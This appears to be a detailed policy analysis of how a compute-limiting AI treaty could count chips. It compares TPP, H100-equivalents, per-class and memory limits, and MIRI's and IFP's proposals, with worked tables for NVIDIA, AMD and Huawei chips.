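One fix is to exclude chips below a minimum performance. The parties would need such a minimum anyway to avoid counting the processors in laptops and games consoles. A natural candidate is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which US export rules adopted as a threshold in 2023.

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is below this floor, so it would not count toward the cap. A country that already held its full 100,000 H100s could add 84,000 H20s and double its total memory bandwidth without exceeding its allowance. Doubling its total 16-bit speed in the same way would take about 670,000 H20s, which would also be legal. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300 and would count as one chip, the same as a GB300.

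Moving the floor does not help much. A floor of 2,000 would include the H20, but also many more games cards, and chipmakers could design products to fall below it. NVIDIA has already done this with the 4,800 threshold, releasing the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market with 11 per cent fewer cores than the RTX 4090, enough to bring it below the limit. A floor with two tests would work better. A chip would count if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and belonged to a data centre product line, or if it had more than 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. This would include the H20 but not the 4090, which has a bandwidth of about 1 terabyte per second.

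Even a well-drafted floor only sorts chips into those that count and those that don't. The H100 and the GB300 are both far above any plausible floor and would count equally, so the owner of 100,000 H100s would still gain by replacing them with GB300s.

### A separate limit for each class of chip

The other fix is to divide chips into classes by performance and give each class its own limit. SALT II, the next US–Soviet agreement, worked this way. It allowed each side a total of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, including at most 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads. The two governments signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

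US policy towards China in 2026 worked in a similar way. In January, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule that ties exports to US sales and offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and the MI325X both qualify. Blackwell chips such as the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, do not, and Hawkins and King report that President Trump considered selling Blackwells to China but decided against it for the time being. A Chinese firm could in effect buy up to 75,000 chips from the middle class and none from the top class.

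Chips differ even within that class. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,920, just under the limit, and is 32 per cent faster than the H200 at 16 bits, with 25 per cent more memory bandwidth. The licence records show 75,000 AMD chips approved for the ride-hailing company DiDi and 75,000 NVIDIA chips for Alibaba. If DiDi's were MI325Xs and Alibaba's were H200s, DiDi was approved for about a third more computing power with the same number of chips.

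An invented example shows how much class limits can achieve. Say that a treaty keeps the total of 100,000 chips but allows only 10,000 with a TPP of 21,000 or more and 30,000 between 4,800 and 21,000, with the other 60,000 below that. A country fills each class with the fastest suitable chip from the table in the first section:

| Class, by TPP | Limit | Chip | Combined 8-bit speed (million TFLOP/s) |
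|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4,800 | 60,000 | H20 | 17.8 |
| 4,800 to below 21,000 | 30,000 | MI325X | 78.5 |
| 21,000 and above | 10,000 | GB300 | 50.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 146.2 |

Under a plain count, 100,000 GB300s would reach 500 million TFLOP/s, so the class limits cut the maximum by about 70 per cent. The weak point is the top class, which has no upper limit on chip performance. If the country replaced its 10,000 GB300s with Rubin GPUs, that class would go from 50 million to 175 million TFLOP/s, and the country's total would rise by 85 per cent, although it had changed only a tenth of its chips. Drafters could ban chips above a set performance, but they would then have to reopen the treaty whenever the parties wanted to use a new generation.

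Narrower classes would leave less room for upgrading within each class, but would require negotiating more limits. They would also make the ceiling rigid, because a country that wanted fewer GB300s and more H200s could not make the exchange unless the treaty specified how many H200s one GB300 was worth. A treaty with such exchange rates for every class would limit the chips' combined performance rather than their number, with one chip model as the unit, much as the Gulf approvals did with the word "equivalent".

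## Rating chips by arithmetic speed, in TPP or H100-equivalents

Converting between chip models requires a quantity that every model has. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues chose arithmetic speed, which can be measured in two units. Total processing performance (TPP) is calculated with a formula from US export law, and H100-equivalents express a chip's speed as a ratio to that of NVIDIA's H100. The two units agree closely for the H20 and the B200. They can differ by half for the GB300, because it is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic and only some definitions count that speed.

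### The formula in US export law

The United States adopted TPP in 2023, partly to simplify the calculations that exporters had to make, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

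TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, the chip can do each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). When a chip multiplies two matrices, it gets each entry of the result by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total, so nearly all of the work is multiply-accumulate operations.

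The 2 reflects chipmakers' convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. An H100 rated at 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. An official who mistook the 989 for MacTOPS and doubled it would give the chip twice its proper rating.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as a 16-bit operation. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format than the inputs to limit rounding errors, but the length of the total doesn't affect the rating.

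The rating covers all the processing units on the chip, so a designer gains nothing by splitting the same circuits among more cores. Under a limit on dies, however, the number of pieces the circuits are split into makes a large difference.

Exporters have to use dense speeds, without the doubling that sparsity usually brings. They also have to use the theoretical peak, which the bureau assumes to be the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

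Some makers don't advertise such a speed, especially for ordinary processors. In those cases CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has analysed more than 900 AI chip products, calculates it by multiplying the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. The result depends on which clock speed is chosen, because many processors have a normal speed and a faster "boost" speed. A hypothetical processor with 64 cores that each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of about 2,100 at 2 billion cycles a second and about 3,150 at 3 billion. CSET uses the boost speed for all cores where the maker gives one, and has asked the US government to set a standard.

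TPP describes a chip's performance under ideal conditions. CSET notes that the calculation assumes proper cooling, no waiting for memory and no operation that depends on the result of another. Real workloads rarely meet all these conditions.

### Why the formula includes bit length

Longer numbers take more computation to process, according to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can therefore usually do about 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length cancels the difference, since 300 × 16 and 600 × 8 both equal 4,800. The bureau uses this example to explain its threshold of 4,800. Without the multiplication, a chip's rating would double or halve depending on the number format.

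Multiplying by bit length also implies that an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one. This describes the circuitry fairly well, but training less well. If developers can train an equally good model with 8-bit numbers, each 8-bit operation is as useful to them as a 16-bit one. NVIDIA's older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's. But the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format (FP8), so the comparison for a developer who trains in FP8 on H100s is between 1,979 TFLOP/s per H100 and 312 TFLOP/s per A100 at 16 bits, a difference of more than six times.

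A 4-bit operation adds only a quarter as much to a chip's TPP as a 16-bit operation does, but MIRI's limit on training runs counts it in full.

### TPP for five chips

The table multiplies each chip's dense speed, in TFLOP/s, by the bit length. The speeds for the H100, B200 and GB300 come from SemiAnalysis, and the Rubin speeds are preliminary figures from NVIDIA.

| Chip | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | TPP |
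|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | none | 15,832 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | none | 2,368 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB300 (one GPU) | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin (one GPU) | 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 | 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 140,000 |

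The two results for the H100 differ only because of rounding. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 989.5, which most sources round down to 989.

The H20 falls just below a threshold in the US rules. Controls begin at a TPP of 2,400 for data-centre chips of moderate "performance density", which is TPP divided by total die area in square millimetres. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, converts 2,400 into 150 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the H20 reaches 148. That gap of 1.3 per cent can decide whether NVIDIA needs a licence. If the rules instead capped an owner's total, each chip would count only 1.3 per cent less towards the cap, so NVIDIA would have little reason to trim the design.

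A ceiling does not need the density test either. A threshold on TPP alone would miss small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, but under a ceiling each of those chips counts against the allowance.

The US rules contain several TPP thresholds, so describing a chip as a multiple of "the threshold" can mislead. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the current TPP thresholds. That matches the threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips of higher density, but both chips are at only 3.3 times the better-known threshold of 4,800.

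### Where bit length stops cancelling out

The choice of column in the table makes practically no difference to the TPP of the H100, H20 or B200. But NVIDIA made the GB300 three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of twice as fast. Its TPP is therefore 60,000, which is 50% more than its 8-bit or 16-bit speed would give.

Whether the extra speed is useful depends on the work. NVIDIA designed its 4-bit format, NVFP4, mainly for running models. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the format stores numbers in blocks of 16 and scales each block by a shared 8-bit factor and the whole matrix by another factor. NVIDIA reports that accuracy is often within about 1 per cent of FP8.

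An owner who trains in 8 bits can use up part of a TPP allowance on speed that the training can't use. IFP found that 8-bit training was still more common than 4-bit in late 2025. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300 and its predecessor, the GB200, at the same speeds of 5,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2,500 at 16. The GB200's 4-bit speed is 10,000 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. Replacing a GB200 with a GB300 would use up 50 per cent more of a TPP allowance and leave 8-bit training no faster on paper.

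The same problem arises between manufacturers. AMD's MI355X performs 5,033 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 10,066 at 4 bits, which gives it a TPP of 40,264. It is slightly faster than the GB300 at 8 bits and has the same memory bandwidth, but under a TPP ceiling a company could hold 149 of them for every 100 GB300s. A company that filled its ceiling with MI355Xs would therefore have 50 per cent more 8-bit training speed than one that filled it with GB300s.

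With Rubin, the break comes between 16 and 8 bits instead. The chip is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP of 140,000 is more than double what its 16-bit speed would give. This matters less for training, since 8-bit training is already common. But a treaty that measured chips by 16-bit speed would badly underrate Rubin and give its makers a reason to keep improving only the shorter formats.

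Shared scaling factors also make the bit length debatable. In NVFP4, each group of 16 4-bit numbers shares one 8-bit factor, which comes to 4.5 bits per number. This is why NVIDIA puts the memory saving over FP8 at about 1.8 times and not 2. The US formula refers to the inputs of the multiplication, which are usually read as 4 bits. If a party insisted on 4.5, the GB300's TPP would be 67,500. A treaty should say that shared factors don't count toward the bit length.

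Drafters could avoid the 4-bit problem by rating chips only in formats of 8 bits or more. They would then have to include both 8-bit formats, floating-point (FP8) and whole-number (INT8), because the GB300 is fast only in FP8 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, of the two, supports only INT8. If the parties chose INT8 alone because both countries' chips support it, 12 GB300s would equal one H100, based on the 165 trillion operations a second that Lockwood lists for the GB300.

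### What "H100-equivalent" can mean

A definition of the H100-equivalent has to specify which measure of performance it compares. The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, has a version of MIRI's treaty. Article II of that version equates one H100-equivalent with 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. For an H100, the two figures are equivalent, since 990 × 16 is 15,840.

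Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold since 2022, the number of H100-equivalents is a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed, in FP8 or INT8, divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major AI companies now widely use them for both training and inference. It adds that other bit lengths or TPP can give different ratios, but that in most cases the choice makes no difference. The GB300 and Rubin are exceptions:

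| Basis of comparison | H100s per GB300 | H100s per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit speed (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| TPP | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Each chip's fastest format, without adjusting for bit length | 7.6 | 17.7 |

NVIDIA uses the comparison in the last row to advertise the GB300's GPU as having 7.5 times the performance of the H100. It compares the newer chip's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed because the H100 has no 4-bit format, so an H100-equivalent can't be defined by 4-bit speed alone. None of these ratios reliably predicts performance when running models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 B300 vs H200* finds that the B300 has an advantage of between 1.6 and 3.7 times over the H200, depending on how fast each user's reply has to arrive.

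MIRI's definition gives both 16-bit speed and TPP but has no rule for chips that score differently on the two, so the GB300's rating is unclear. In the book's version, which has no separate memory limit, the 16 H100-equivalents allowed outside monitored facilities could mean either six or four GB300s, and either three Rubin chips or one. At 50 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s training in 8 bits would take 731 days to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table shows how long the permitted GB300s would take at the same utilisation.

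| Basis | GB300s allowed | Days with 8-bit training | Days with 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 6 | 772 | 257 |
| TPP | 4 | 1,157 | 386 |

Whether 16-bit speed or TPP is the better basis depends partly on how training methods develop. If people train in 8 bits, 16-bit speed gives almost the intended result, and TPP is stricter than MIRI needs. If they learn to train well in 4 bits, neither basis preserves the two years MIRI had in mind, although TPP comes closer.

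One organisation can use more than one basis. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) measures large groups of chips by their highest dense FLOP/s in any 8-, 16- or 32-bit format. For NVIDIA's recent chips, this gives the same ratios as the sales database. But the Ascend 910C's 8-bit operations are on whole numbers and so are not FLOPs. On a literal reading, the 910C would therefore be rated by its 16-bit speed and the H100 by its 8-bit speed. That would make one 910C equal to about 0.4 of an H100, compared with nearly 0.8 in the sales database. A negotiator who took one figure from each source could be wrong about China's stock by a factor of two.

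### 989 or 990

MIRI's two treaty texts also differ slightly on the H100's 16-bit speed. The book's version rounds it to 990 TFLOP/s, while Scher and colleagues use 989, so sixteen chips have a combined speed of 15,840 TFLOP/s in one text and 15,824 in the other. These are also the TPP ratings that the two texts give for a single H100, because the chip limit and the bit length both happen to be 16.

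The difference is only 0.1 per cent, but on a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents it comes to about 1,000 chips. It can also determine whether a group complies with a small limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored groups at a total TPP of 253,184, or 16 × 15,824. Under the US rule that the highest result counts, each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a group of exactly 16 would have 253,312 and break a limit that MIRI wrote to allow it. With the book's figures the limit is 253,440, and the same group would be within it.

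Published speeds can change as well. The rounder figures in NVIDIA's early H100 data sheet work out to a TPP of 16,000. If the parties had set one H100-equivalent at that value, a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 10,600 more H100s than one based on 15,832.

The version of the H100 makes a bigger difference. MIRI specifies the SXM, but the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a hardware page for users of its computing cluster, also lists a PCIe version at 1,513 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity. The PCIe version's TPP is 12,104, or 76 per cent of the SXM's.

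### Arguments for each unit

TPP already has a legal definition, in a US rule that covers sparsity, chips with several bit lengths and what counts as an operation. Treaty drafters would otherwise have to work these out themselves. Exporters know how to apply the rule. The export regulations, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, require companies applying for a licence to ship AI chips to state the total TPP of each item, summed across the individual chips. TPP also needs no reference product, so the unit doesn't change if NVIDIA revises a data sheet.

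Another weakness of TPP is that it is defined in US law. If a treaty simply referred to that definition, the United States could change every party's ceiling by amending its own regulations. Drafters can avoid this by copying the formula into the treaty, though they should still expect to revise it one day. In 2006 the US government replaced an earlier formula for rating computers, which also took short numbers into account, because it had not kept up with advances in computer design, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

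H100-equivalents are much easier to grasp than TPP. Few people have a feel for a TPP of 1.58 billion, but many who follow AI can picture 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for using a reference chip, and it chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

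But the H100 is ageing. By the time Epoch AI published that total, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In ten years, few officials may have seen a working H100, and inspectors might struggle to find one to test. The problem is less serious if the treaty gives the unit a fixed numerical value, like that of horsepower, which engineers still use.

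H100-equivalents and TPP are interchangeable once the parties fix the TPP of one H100-equivalent. If it is 15,832, a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents equals a total TPP of 1.5832 billion, so the parties can write the law in one unit and explain it to the public in the other. Whether to count 4-bit speed matters more than which unit they choose.

The United States and China would probably disagree about whether to count 4-bit speed. Counting it would make each GB300, which American companies hold in large numbers, use up 50 per cent more of the American allowance. It would not change the rating of China's Ascend 910C, which has no 4-bit format. American negotiators could object that their companies train in 8 bits, and Chinese negotiators could reply that this may not last.

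There is a good case for leaving 4-bit speed out of a ceiling meant to limit training for now, because the rating should reflect what developers can do with a chip. But a chipmaker could then design a chip with very high 4-bit speed and modest 8-bit speed, which would get a low rating and become very valuable if 4-bit training began to work. The treaty could guard against this by counting 4-bit speed for any chip that is more than three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The GB300, at exactly three times, would keep its lower rating.

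### Wording for a conversion table

A conversion table lists the agreed rating of each chip model, so that nobody has to consult data sheets or argue about formats when adding up a stock. The treaty text then needs only a few clauses:

1. A chip's rating is its peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. One multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Scaling factors that several numbers share do not add to the bit length.
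2. If a chip supports several number formats, its rating is the highest result among formats of 8 bits or more, including whole-number formats. If its 4-bit speed is more than three times its highest speed in those formats, the 4-bit result also counts.
3. The table in the annex gives the rating of each chip version, per package. It takes precedence over any data sheet.
4. One H100-equivalent is a rating of 15,832, whatever changes NVIDIA makes to the H100 or its published specifications. The parties add up ratings first and round only the total.
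5. For a version that is not in the table, the holder applies clauses 1 and 2 to the highest speeds that the manufacturer has published, until the parties agree on a rating.

The annex might begin like this. For comparison, the last column shows what the rating would be if 4-bit speed always counted, as it does in US law.

| Chip version (one package) | Highest 8-bit speed | Rating | H100-equivalents | Rating with 4-bit speed |
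|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe | 1,513 | 12,104 | 0.76 | 12,104 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 2,368 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 36,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 54,000 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.53 | 60,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 40,264 | 2.54 | 40,264 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary) | 17,500 | 140,000 | 8.84 | 140,000 |
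| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 | 12,000 to 12,800 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 12,000 to 12,800 |

The B300 and GB300 need separate rows even though they are versions of the same GPU, which NVIDIA calls "Blackwell Ultra". Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the versions NVIDIA sells in GB200 and GB300 systems are about 10 per cent faster than the standalone chips. An inspector who found a Blackwell Ultra GPU would have to know which product it came in before looking up its rating.

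Huawei's row would take the most negotiation. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so they assumed it was about twice the 16-bit speed, for which they found figures of 780 and 800 TFLOP/s. The older 910B's speed is less certain. Sources usually give its 16-bit speed as 320 TFLOP/s, but figures for its variants range from 280 to 400, which would put its TPP anywhere from 4,480 to 6,400. Before the parties could fill in that row, China would have to either disclose each variant's speed or accept the highest figure for all of them.

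## Adding limits on memory

An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so a country with a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 669,000 H20s. On paper, those chips would train models no faster than 100,000 H100s, but they would have eight times the total memory bandwidth. If the ceiling is also meant to limit how many AI systems the country can run, drafters have to consider adding a limit on memory.

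### Why a chip that writes text waits for memory

A language model produces each token by passing numbers that represent the text through a series of layers. In each layer the chip multiplies those numbers by some of the model's weights. An H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a large model's weights, so the chip has to fetch weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), use them and overwrite them with the next ones. Each token depends on the one before it, so for the next token the chip returns to the first layer and reads the weights again.

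This sets an upper bound on the speed of a single reply:

reads of the weights per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, which fill 70 gigabytes, the bound is 48 tokens a second on an H100 (3,350 ÷ 70) and 57 on an H20 (4,000 ÷ 70). The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations for the whole model. An H100 could do that about 14,100 times a second and an H20 about 2,100 times. An H100 that writes one reply at a time therefore uses only 0.3 per cent of its arithmetic speed.

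Operators reduce this waste by serving many requests together, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for one token of every reply. If the chip had to read only the weights, an H100 could work on about 295 replies at once before arithmetic became the limit, and an H20 could work on about 37.

But each request also has its own data. The chip stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. It has to read a request's cache for each new token, and one read usually can't serve several requests. Longer texts therefore use more bandwidth for reading caches.

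Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. At 4 bits, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's combined bandwidth is 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds, and a single user could get about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the rack could produce about 667,000 tokens a second, almost 600 times as many. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the rack's output, mostly because the chips also have to process each new user's input. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, this limit is reached at only 130 users.

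Real systems can run faster or slower than these bounds imply. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one read of its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of the writing stage when bandwidth is the limit. But when Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs, the chips reached only about 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth and 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. The bandwidth figure also reflects time the chips spend sending data to one another.

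### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA's H20 has far less TPP than the H100 but more memory bandwidth and 20 per cent more memory. In spring 2025 IFP urged the US government to stop NVIDIA from delivering more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Those chips would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s.

The United States banned exports of the H100 to China but allowed the H20, which IFP argued was 20 per cent faster at inference. IFP also argued that inference had become part of developing advanced models. Developers use inference to generate training data and to let models practise on tasks, and newer models give better answers when they have more computing power to reason with.

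The order's size depends on the unit. The 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s in TPP and 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. Comparing chip counts, IFP called the order more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI cluster. The two were about equal in processing performance.

Shortly after IFP published its case, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports because of rules on Chinese supercomputers. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 NVIDIA's fourth-best chip and said that sales would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that export restrictions mainly helped Huawei. IFP had already answered that argument by estimating that Huawei's best chip was about 60 per cent as good as an H100 for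 inference, and it thought Huawei might have enough stockpiled parts for only about a million of these chips.

The H20 is fairly described as "fourth-best" in arithmetic speed, but it has more memory bandwidth than the H100. The workload determines which ranking matters, as a calculation for two eight-chip servers shows. The calculation assumes that each server runs one copy of the 70-gigabyte model at peak speed, with no delays between chips.

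| Work | Eight H100s (tokens/s) | Eight H20s (tokens/s) | H20s relative to H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 383 | 457 | 1.19 |
| As many short requests as fit (0.25 GB of cache each) | 95,000 | 17,000 | 0.18 |
| As many long requests as fit (10 GB of cache each) | 2,400 | 2,900 | 1.22 |

In the middle row, the H20s have room for 2,792 requests but need 165 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token of each. The H100s have room for 2,280 and need 24 milliseconds. IFP's 20 per cent is therefore about right for long texts and for users who want the fastest possible reply, but far off for a service that answers millions of short questions. The table also leaves out the processing of users' input, which an H100 does 6.7 times as fast as an H20.

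Since then the work has moved towards the bottom row. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark built from recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. In its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of that input is earlier conversation, which the chips can read from the cache instead of processing it again.

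Models have also grown, which makes the H20 less useful for running them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than the 768 gigabytes of memory in eight H20s. Quilici and colleagues found that even the H200, with nearly 50 per cent more memory than the H20, couldn't compete with newer chips on this model when serving many users at once, because the H200 ran out of HBM. Owners can join several servers to hold a larger model, but the H20 was probably a bigger concern in 2025 than it would be now.

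### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that tries to measure a chip's capacity for inference directly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much faster than FLOP/s, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

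The index compares how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle, with the GB300 as the unit. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that one GB300 can handle about 25 times as much as an H100 on the agent work that Epoch AI modelled. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory capacity.

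This is probably partly because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory, leaving only the rest for users' caches. Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for caches. Eight GB300 GPUs have 2,224, which leaves 1,724, or 12 times as much. With the 70-gigabyte model, the ratio falls to 3.8. An estimate such as Epoch AI's therefore depends heavily on the size of the model the chips are running.

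SemiAnalysis observed the same effect in practice. The B300 has about 50 per cent more memory than the B200, but when running DeepSeek V4 Pro it had room for the caches of 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200.

Links between chips account for another part of the gain over the H100. On the index, a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon. Without the larger group, the gain over the H100 would be about 13-fold instead of 25-fold. A group of 72 can keep one copy of the weights, while nine groups of eight need nine copies, and each read of the weights can serve more users in the larger group. Neither TPP nor memory bandwidth reflects these advantages. The 1.9 figure may slightly overstate the effect of the links, because the GB300 is also about 10 per cent faster at arithmetic than the B300. But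 links may also contribute to the remaining 13-fold gain, since each Blackwell GPU has twice the link speed of an H100.

In published tests, the gain is large for some work and much smaller for other work. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, using DeepSeek V4 Pro with a set minimum speed for each user. This result is the company's best case, but it makes Epoch AI's estimate more plausible because the H200 is stronger for inference than the H100. In SemiAnalysis's test with DeepSeek R1, an older and smaller model, the B300 reached at most 3.7 times the H200's performance.

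The advantage of large groups also varies. Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers were better value than 72-chip racks for running the MiniMax M3 model. They attribute much of this to immature software and expect the racks to improve. Software can also change how individual chips rank. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes rewriting the software for running one DeepSeek model on B200s. Peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and higher than in any comparable published GB300 test.

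The index would make a poor legal unit, because the parties would have to keep renegotiating the workload it is based on. It is more useful as a check on simpler units. If one GB300 can do the work of 25 H100s when running agents, a ceiling that counts it as 2.5 H100s undercounts it tenfold on that work, and a ceiling on bandwidth would undercount it by about as much.

### MIRI's second limit

MIRI added a memory limit to its draft treaty in April 2026. The draft already limited unregistered groups of chips to 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners must register a group that exceeds either limit.

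The aim is to stop anyone from secretly training a large model on many small, unregistered groups of chips. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of doing so and requires five times as many groups, which makes discovery more likely. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

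The table shows how many chips of each model an owner could keep in one unregistered group. It uses TPP as US law defines it, with 4-bit speed included.

| Chip | Allowed by TPP (253,440) | Allowed by memory (1,280 GB) | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 16 | Equal |
| NVIDIA H20 | 107 | 13 | Memory |
| NVIDIA H200 | 16 | 9 | Memory |
| AMD MI325X | 12 | 5 | Memory |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 19 to 21 | 10 | Memory |
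| NVIDIA B200 | 7 | 7 | Equal |
| NVIDIA GB300 (one GPU) | 4 | 4 | TPP, narrowly |
| NVIDIA Rubin (one GPU) | 1 | 4 | TPP |

The limit changes most for the H20. Under the old definition, an owner could keep 107 H20s in one unregistered group, with eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s, but the new limit is 13.

The TPP limit would allow 4.2 GB300s and the memory limit 4.6, so either one allows four whole chips. If MIRI's computing limit is read as 16-bit speed, it would allow six GB300s, but the memory limit would still allow only four. Adding the memory limit therefore removes the ambiguity for the GB300, but not for Rubin, because the memory limit allows four Rubin GPUs, which is more than either reading of the computing limit allows.

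The wording still needs work, because MIRI describes the change as a limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the treaty text refers to "accelerator memory". NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that can run AI models, has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, a different type of memory. Thirteen of these cards come just under the limit if all accelerator memory counts, but the limit never applies to them if only HBM counts.

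### Bandwidth or capacity

MIRI chose to limit memory capacity, while IFP proposed a memory bandwidth limit for export controls. IFP also considered restricting any data-centre AI chip packaged with a type of HBM that already requires an export licence when shipped separately. That would have avoided setting a new threshold, but IFP thought a bandwidth figure would be easier to update.

Move the Needle's *Why does AI need so much memory to answer a question?* (2026) compares memory to a warehouse that supplies a kitchen. Capacity is the size of the warehouse and bandwidth is the width of its doors. A cap on a country's total stock would treat some chips very differently depending on which of the two measures it used. The table shows how many of each chip a country could hold under each measure, to the nearest thousand, if the cap were set at 100,000 H100s. The arithmetic column counts only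 8-bit and 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Capacity (8 million GB) | Bandwidth (335,000 TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 669,000 | 83,000 | 84,000 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 100,000 | 57,000 | 70,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 76,000 | 31,000 | 56,000 |
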